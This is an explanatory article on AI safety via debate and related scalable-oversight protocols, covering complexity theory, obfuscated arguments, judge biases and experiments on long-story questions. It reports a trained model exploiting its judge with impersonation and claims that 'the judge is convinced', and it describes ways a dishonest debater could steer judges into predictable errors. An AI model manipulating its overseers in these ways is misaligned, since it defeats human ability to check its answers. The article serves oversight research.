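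For example, suppose a verifier wants to know how many of the four true-or-false assignments to x and y satisfy "x or y". The answer is 3, but a dishonest prover claims 4. The verifier rewrites the formula as x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, and asks the prover to add up its values at y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable. The correct sum is 1 + x, which is 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, for a total of 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send a different expression, such as 1 + 2x.

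Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the prover's expression and the correct one agree only at x = 0. The verifier picks a random number for x. If it picks 5, the prover's expression gives 11 and the correct one gives 6, so the prover now has to defend another false number. The verifier does the same with y, then puts both random numbers into the original formula and compares the result with the prover's. If it picks from 1,009 numbers and does its arithmetic with remainders after division by 1,009, the prover has at most a 1 in 1,009 chance of escaping detection at each step.

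This method needs a formula that still gives an answer when x is 5, although 5 is neither true nor false. A human judge can say whether a clause in a contract is acceptable, but nobody can ask the judge about a clause that is "5 acceptable". *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical results therefore do not carry over to tasks that depend on human judgement or an outside database. Theorists call such a source an oracle because they can see its answers but not how it produces them.

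### Two provers who oppose each other

A second prover removes the need for this arithmetic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets up debate as a game between two models, usually called Alice and Bob, in which one wins exactly when the other loses. Bob looks for the weak point in Alice's claim, so the judge needs no random questions.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. If Alice answers "Alaska", the judge cannot tell whether there is somewhere better. If Bob can reply, he can name a better place, so Alice can win only by naming the best one. Bob says "Bali", Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument without listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

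Irving and colleagues measured what each further turn adds by treating the judge as a fast computer program and the debaters as perfect players:

| Turns | What the judge has to go on | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | P |
| One | Alice's evidence | NP |
| Two | Alice's evidence and Bob's reply | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | n alternating statements | ΣₙP |
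| Polynomially many | A debate whose length may grow with the question | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that a fast program can answer alone, and NP contains those where a fast program can check evidence that the answer is "yes". For instance, checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one. Computer scientists believe that the higher levels contain harder questions, but have not proved it.

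The theorem for the last row is that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge and a debate of polynomial length in which perfect play gives the right answer. The proof is short because every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a question about a game: does Alice have a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on, until a quick check comes out in her favour? Alice can win whatever Bob does if the answer is yes, and otherwise Bob can win whatever Alice does.

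Halving a long computation shows why this rewriting is possible. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. She states what was in the computer's memory halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the error. After they repeat this 100 times, each time on the half Bob chose, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Each of Alice's statements is fairly short because the computation uses limited memory.

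Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two champions play the rest of the game and count the score at the end.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues also give a protocol for counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. She has to say how many are from 1 to 50 and how many are from 51 to 100, and the two counts must add up to 26. Bob then names a half whose count is wrong, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

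| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 + 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 + 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 + 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 100 |

Alice is now claiming that 100 is prime, and the judge can refute her by dividing it by 2. The judge has checked six additions and one number, without counting any primes. Alice could choose where to put her extra prime, but she had to put it somewhere. If she had said 25 and split every range correctly, Bob would have had no false claim to point out.

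The amount of work the protocol saves the judge grows quickly with the size of the problem. To count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would check about 100 additions and whether one number is prime. The best known counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a thousand trillion. The protocol reduces only the judge's work, because Bob still has to know the true count in each half.

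### Reading 33 bits of a billion-gate computation

The judge can read even less if Alice writes out her whole computation at the start and Bob points to one wrong step. Debate theorists call this cross-examination, an idea that Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020. Bob asks no questions, unlike the examiner in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, who questions a model to look for contradictions between its answers.

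Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine one or two bits (zeros or ones) into a new bit. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. Bob gives the number of that gate, and the judge reads its value and its inputs.

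The number of bits the judge reads is at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3

In a circuit with 2³⁰ (about a billion) gates, Bob needs 30 bits to name one gate, and the judge then reads three one-bit values, for a total of 33 bits. Checking every gate at one per second would take 34 years.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide a given problem its Debate Query Complexity. Their main theorem extends the method from a single circuit to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The judge's reasoning at the end of such a debate is also a computation, which needs at most nᶜ gates for a question of n bits, where c is a fixed number. Alice writes out this computation as well, Bob points to a wrong gate, and the judge reads at most c × log₂(n) + 3 bits. With n = 1,000 and c = 3, that is again a billion gates and about 33 bits.

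So O(log n) bits are enough, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n once n is large. The theorem also includes the converse, so the problems for which O(log n) bits are enough are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing a fixed hint of limited length for each length of question.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the values of those before it, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different bits across all the values those bits could take. A judge who chooses bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

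Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to decide a million-bit question, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and their method would take 43 bits if the judge's computation had n² gates, where n is the question's length in bits (so a trillion gates here). It may be hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more bits than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound they cite for such problems is about 5n.

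Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time. Reading the value of a gate takes a moment, but deciding whether a contract clause is fair may take an hour and still yield one bit. The judge also needs to know which gate Bob has named and what feeds into it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory suggests.

### Claims that hinge on one detail

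Bob could expose Alice's extra prime because he knew which half was wrong. If he had picked a half at random each time, he would have followed the error to the end in only one debate out of 64. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, he would have had almost no chance. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may not know which half is wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol for cases where Bob cannot tell which part of a claim is false. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob can then object that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses, or he can pick one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities chosen to suit the argument. Alice splits that claim in the same way, and after a fixed number of levels the judge checks a single claim directly.

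In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support her. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she has lied about at least 17. If Bob picks one of her 66 papers at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of exposing her. If she says that only 50 papers support her, she may have lied about only one, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50.

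Li and colleagues measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each smaller claim a weight, so that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, his probability of picking an error is at least 1/ρ.

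With d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that probability is at least one in 64, and about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every claim at the bottom would mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if human judgement is an oracle. Any checker that reliably finds the truth needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ, even with an honest Bob's help. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to every question, not just the hardest ones.

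This limit is a problem for mathematical proofs. A proof is valid only if every step is, so ρ is 200 for a proof of 200 steps. If the rules allow a value that high, Bob's random choice has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a single bad step. If they don't, Alice loses even when her proof is correct. Debate over ordinary proofs therefore still needs an opponent who can find the flaw.

### Doing without an opponent

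Debate requires two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions can be relied on, so they returned to a single prover and asked when it could work with human judgement.

If a result depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, the judge has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues restrict one of their methods to robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small share of the judgements change. They argue that this requirement is natural because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could reverse would not mean much. Asking several people and taking the majority answer can make a task more robust.

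In outline, the model commits to an answer for every question that a person would have to answer during the computation. It then uses classical methods to prove that these answers lead to its result, and the judge asks real people a random sample of the questions. If changing up to 5% of the answers could not alter the result, a model with a false result must have answered more than 5% of the questions falsely. A sample of 59 questions would then catch the model at least 95% of the time.

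A model might still adapt its later answers to the judge's earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by saving a copy of the model's state and restoring it before each question, so the model answers every question without any memory of the others. This works only if the judge controls the computer that runs the model, and the guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the judge does not reset.

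Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on votes about images of handwritten digits. A small classifier gave a verdict on each of many random sets of six pixels from an image, and the majority decided whether the image showed a given digit. With 2²⁶ verdicts (about 67 million), the judge had to check only about 80 and took an eighth as long as running the whole vote. The prover took about 60 times as long as the vote. A judge could also have estimated the result of such a simple vote by sampling verdicts without a prover, so the experiment mainly tests speed.

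A person can also play the verifier. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, a person reviews a model's claim with small random checks. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once there is enough evidence or rejects it if any check fails. The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and fails one, a randomly chosen check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. Reaching 95% confidence this way takes 59 checks, so checking all 20 requirements in turn would be quicker.

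Random checks are more useful when a false claim is likely to fail each of them. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with ten rows and ten columns, and gives the result as C. Recomputing C by hand takes 1,000 multiplications. A person can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times r. This takes about 100 multiplications and some additions, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. The chance that it passes five such checks, each with a new random column, is at most 1 in 32.

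The paper also allows for human mistakes. If the person does each check correctly only 90% of the time, five checks fall just short of 95% confidence, so six are needed. With six checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct table is only 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if the model answers every question properly. The researchers have not yet tested this with people. In simulations where a second model did the checking, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

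### What the guarantees depend on

The PSPACE theorem applies to perfect play. If Alice falsely claims 26 primes and Bob disputes the wrong half, she wins. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, but they say experiments must determine whether this is true in a given setting. Debaters with limited computing power may be unable to find a flaw even when they know one exists.

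The judge also has to get the final step right, because it decides the debate. A dishonest debater can choose a final step that the judge is likely to get wrong. For example, Alice could claim that her extra prime is 91 instead of 100. A judge who tries dividing by only 2, 3 and 5 would accept 91 as prime, although it is 7 × 13, and Bob would lose despite his correct choices.

Finally, the debaters must be able to split the claim into steps that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from earlier results. By naming the first mistake, Alice accepts everything before it. The judge may then only have to decide whether one sentence follows from three others, and can sometimes do so without understanding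 every word. Irving and colleagues doubt that readers will find this fully reassuring, since a debater might slip in a sentence that only looks logical.

Some claims do not split well. If Alice says that a simulation of 100 coin tosses came up heads every time, each toss is plausible, but the whole sequence is almost impossible. The halving method would not expose the problem, because it checks one step at a time. A conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence is also hard to split, because debaters examine one line of argument, but the judge has to weigh all the evidence together.

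### A first test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge. They could not lie about the pixels.

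The debaters chose each pixel by searching through possible continuations of the debate, with 10,000 trial runs per move and full access to the judge. In the main version, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it, and the honest debater won an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. In the other version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar not tied to a digit | Honest debater wins, liar tied to a digit |
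|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit added 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Without that rule, the liar could change which digit it claimed to fit the pixels already revealed. The prime-counting debate uses the same principle, since Alice has to stand by the number she gave at the start.

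The comparison is with random pixels rather than pixels chosen by a single debater, so it does not show how debate would do against consultancy. The debaters also had information the judge lacked, and their search came much closer to perfect play than a language model's arguments are likely to.

Even so, the liar won on 11% of the images when the debaters revealed six pixels, most often by passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was partly because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. If they had been allowed to reveal blank pixels, an honest debater could have proved that a 5 was not an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

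## Arguments too large to refute and judges who err

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described experiments in which people debated physics problems, including one about a ball on a string, before human judges. The judges were online workers selected to be careful readers who were weak at physics. To qualify, they had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

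### Debaters who change what they mean

A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. Suppose Alice says the friction on a train is "small". If Bob attacks a step that ignores friction, she says she meant too small to matter. If he attacks a step that needs some friction, she says she meant small but not zero.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. Bob can later ask the copy what "small" meant. The copy hasn't seen the later discussion, which would reveal the step in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. Alice must either settle the details in advance or risk her copy giving a contradictory answer that Bob can quote to the judge.

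They call this cross-examination. Like making Alice write out a whole computation, it forces her to commit to her answers before she knows which one Bob will dispute. Nobody can copy a person, so for human debates they proposed bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

### One false step in a thousand

Even with cross-examination, a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, although neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

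They give a method in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can split both claims in a similar way to get four, one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

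For simplicity, suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. Bob doesn't know which one, so each step looks 99.9% likely to be true. If he challenges one at random, he will pick a true step 999 times out of 1,000 and lose. He can honestly tell the judge only that there is a mistake somewhere.

A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge would find it very hard to tell the two debates apart. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After checking 100 random steps without finding an error, the judge should be only 53% confident that it is sound. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 950 steps, which would take 79 hours at five minutes each.

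Bob can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument fails, just as mathematicians often know that a number is not prime without knowing its factors. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Alice argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob can prove that she is wrong, but if he could always say which of these two claims was false, he could find the factors.

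They concede that a judge might see through this example, because testing whether a number is prime is plainly easier than finding its factors. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, since the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments they published each had about 30 claims, even though the debaters had written out less than half of each argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

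An expert may also know the answer from experience with similar problems but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Knowing the answer then doesn't help the expert find the flaw in an argument that uses different reasoning.

Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving has since said that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so their failure to find any is weak evidence that language models don't produce them.

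### Making Alice write out every step

One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have Alice write out her whole argument, as in the billion-gate computation, but in steps that a person could check. The judge rules only on the step that Bob calls wrong, and if Bob names none, Alice's answer stands.

With 1,000 steps, Bob has 1,000 manageable checks to do instead of one infeasible search. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, Alice would now have to write out the divisions that prove it, and there are far too many.

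The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computing power. The original PSPACE theorem let both debaters compute without limit. In this protocol, the honest debater does only slightly more work than is proportional to the length of the argument, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The debaters must be able to predict accurately how a person would judge each step. People may judge the same step differently, so in a second version of the protocol the debaters estimate what percentage of people would make a given judgment. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough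 to 75%.

This version works only if the conclusion doesn't depend too closely on the percentages. If every percentage is off by up to one point, the probability of reaching the conclusion must not change by more than K points. The number of people the judge must ask grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the one disputed question when K is 1, although a tighter proof might need far fewer.

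The more basic limitation is that someone has to be able to write the argument down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer by a short route even when an argument a person could check would be too long to write down, in which case an honest Alice can't defend a true answer.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Another reply lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten and gives Bob an easier task. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

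1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice splits her claim into parts. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, including how the parts depend on one another.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
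4. She splits that part in the same way. If Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for it, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict.

Suppose Alice's false claim has ten parts, one of them false. She picks one part and splits it into ten, then does the same with one of the new parts, for three rounds in all. Neither she nor Bob can locate the flaw. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true in the first round, 99% in the second and 99.9% in the third. These estimates are consistent, because a part with a 10% chance of containing the flaw splits into ten pieces with a 1% chance each.

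At the end, Alice can say that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore do as well as she does by being honest about his uncertainty, which would have lost him an ordinary debate.

But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all 1,000 steps are true. Alice, who knows they are true, says that 99.9% is too low and gains 0.001 every time. The true argument scores higher than the false one, but the difference is so small that it would take on the order of a thousand debates to notice.

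The protocol therefore requires stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts have little effect on the conclusion. The measure of stability is ρ, which Li and colleagues also use. In their example, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. To deny her conclusion outright, Bob has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 do not, which lowers his average estimate for the 66 to 74% or less. If Alice knows that all 66 support her, she can pick one and gain about 0.26.

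Alice must also know the correct answer to every part she names. Even if she does, the protocol will reject a correct argument if she can only split her claim in unstable ways. Mathematical proofs are again the difficult case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a program such as Lean could check the mathematical claims, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

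Bob may need a lot of computing power to find estimates that Alice can't fault. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. The factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

The guarantee also covers only Alice's average reward over many questions. The judge can't tell from a single debate whether its answer is right, so the result is more useful for training than for evaluation. Li and colleagues later obtained a guarantee for each question. In their version, Bob can also use the same strategy against any Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on hers. An early version of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, and a corrected version followed in July 2026.

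### Errors a debater can predict

A debater can find the flaw in an opponent's argument and still lose. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates from their 2024 study in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of these the judge made its own logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument.

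The other twelve used questions about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. In two more, it drew an inattentive judge towards an incomplete part of the question.

If a judge's mistakes are random, repeating the judgement reduces them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a debater can learn to predict them. Suppose a judge always misjudges the same 1% of steps. An argument of 1,000 steps will contain about ten of them. If the debate ends on a random step, the judge will be wrong 1% of the time, but a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten steps will win every time.

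Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist, makes this argument in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on debate. Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy but warns that a jury can make matters worse if its members share a bias. The table shows how often a majority is right if jurors decide independently.

| Chance that each juror is right | Jury of three | Jury of nine |
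|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |

The second row is the worrying case. Jurors who are right 70% of the time on ordinary questions may be right only 40% of the time on the question a dishonest debater picks, and in that case adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. A jury helps if its members have different blind spots, so that no single question misleads most of them.

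Such jurors may be hard to find. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), biases influenced human judges whatever kind of reason they gave for their verdicts. Tests of juries have had mixed results. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 46% to 65% in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In *SLMJury* (2026), the best AI jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

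Theory so far offers little protection against judges' errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats debate as a shortcut through a longer procedure that would be impractical to carry out in full. If the full procedure would reach the wrong verdict because people share a mistake, a faithful shortcut will reach it too. The post proposes changes to the debate itself, but presents these as likely to solve only part of the problem.

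### Judging a model trained to persuade

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, and it learned to exploit its judge with impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When they deliberately weakened the judge, letting the model answer a critic raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a critique alone. Arcadia Alignment found that exploitation can appear even without training. Its researchers generated ten candidates at a time and kept the one that did best with the judge. This raised accuracy by 20% to 40%, but sometimes also favoured candidates that exploited the judge's errors.

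If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and a model writes ten wrong answers to a question it can't solve, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the judge's verdicts are independent. An evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's errors on the trained model's own answers, using questions with known answers, and measure them again after further training.

Researchers disagree about how far people can control models much more capable than themselves. In August 2026 Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI safety plans, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor any close to them could align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

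## Debates over a text the judge cannot read

Researchers have had to test whether debate helps real judges, because they cannot settle the question by theory. The longest series of experiments uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In most experiments, only the debaters can read the story. In the first experiments, in 2022, debate did not help judges. By 2024 it was raising their accuracy by a wide margin, although those experiments used models that are now obsolete.

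### Two answers and a quotation checker

The researchers choose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that readers without a time limit got right. They keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and each debater defends one.

The debaters write short arguments over several rounds and can respond to each other. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations, so each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used three rounds with up to 150 words per argument. Their software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. They note that without verified quotations, a debater could make up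 a story in which the wrong answer is right.

Verifying a quote proves that the words are in the story, but not that they support the debater's answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), one question was what an alien ship is most concerned about. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The other side replied by quoting the ship's statement that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers.

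The reply also included the claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is missing from a story, but the opponent would have a strong reason to quote any passage that did mention them. If the opponent quotes none, the judge has some evidence that the claim is true.

Judges usually give a probability for each answer and not just a verdict. Michael and colleagues scored them with the formula

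log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 80% sure scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong, and a judge who gives both answers 50% always scores −1. Over many debates, judges do best by reporting what they really believe.

### Short arguments that did not help

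In the first experiment, the judges had only 90 seconds to look at the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The 194 judges, recruited online, saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both sides' quotations and arguments. The table gives their accuracy, grouped by how the researchers chose the wrong answer.

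| Wrong answer chosen because | Story alone | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled readers in a hurry | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped in all three groups, but adding the arguments reduced the gain. Parrish and colleagues suspected this was because each writer had argued without seeing the other side, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading arguments. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 also said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

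The researchers therefore added a round of counter-arguments, including the reply about the bounty hunters. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgment, and let them decline to answer. The judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, and the difference in wrong answers almost disappeared when the scoring gave judges a stronger reason to decline if unsure.

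Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate might not suit reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical questions. Their test was harder for debate to pass than the later ones because the judges in the comparison group already had both sides' quotations and some time with the story. The arguments could help only by adding something to that evidence.

### People debating people

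Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and the debates ran until the judge stopped them. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were on the research team. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some debates and consultancies, but the judges were always people.

| | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
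|---|---|---|
| Human debaters or consultants | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

At the start, the judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so their direct-answer baseline was close to guessing. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

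With human debaters, the ten-point advantage of debate was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges did worse with consultants even though consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%). Michael and colleagues think consultants need more quotations because the judge has no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

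GPT-4 gave judges fewer useful quotations than people did, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one, perhaps because catching it in a clumsy lie settled the question, while an honest consultant could not fully remove their doubts. GPT-4's good result in consultancy is therefore weak evidence of how judges would do with a more persuasive model.

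The experiment had weaknesses. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, and the group of participants changed in between. Their analysis of why judges erred covers only about 25 wrong verdicts for each protocol. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could respond to each other's opening statements.

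Judges were also overconfident. Those who heard human consultants scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have received for answering 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds lowered their average by at most about 0.2. If they had answered with 74% confidence every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. Only the judges of human debates did better than −1, averaging −0.89.

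### Models debating models

A few months later, Khan and colleagues put far more work into making AI debaters persuasive and got a clear benefit from them. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most convincing one. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 recruits, gave 953 judgments on 47 questions.

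| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | not tested | 93% |

The 60% figure above comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. For the AI judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without help and judging with the story, while consultancy closed about 13%. Human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their verdicts. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those rose to 94%.

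Khan and colleagues then studied what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters from four models, and had some of the debaters choose the best of several arguments or revise their arguments after criticism. They gave each debater an Elo rating based on a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5 doing the same had −60, so the first should win about 76% of debates between them.

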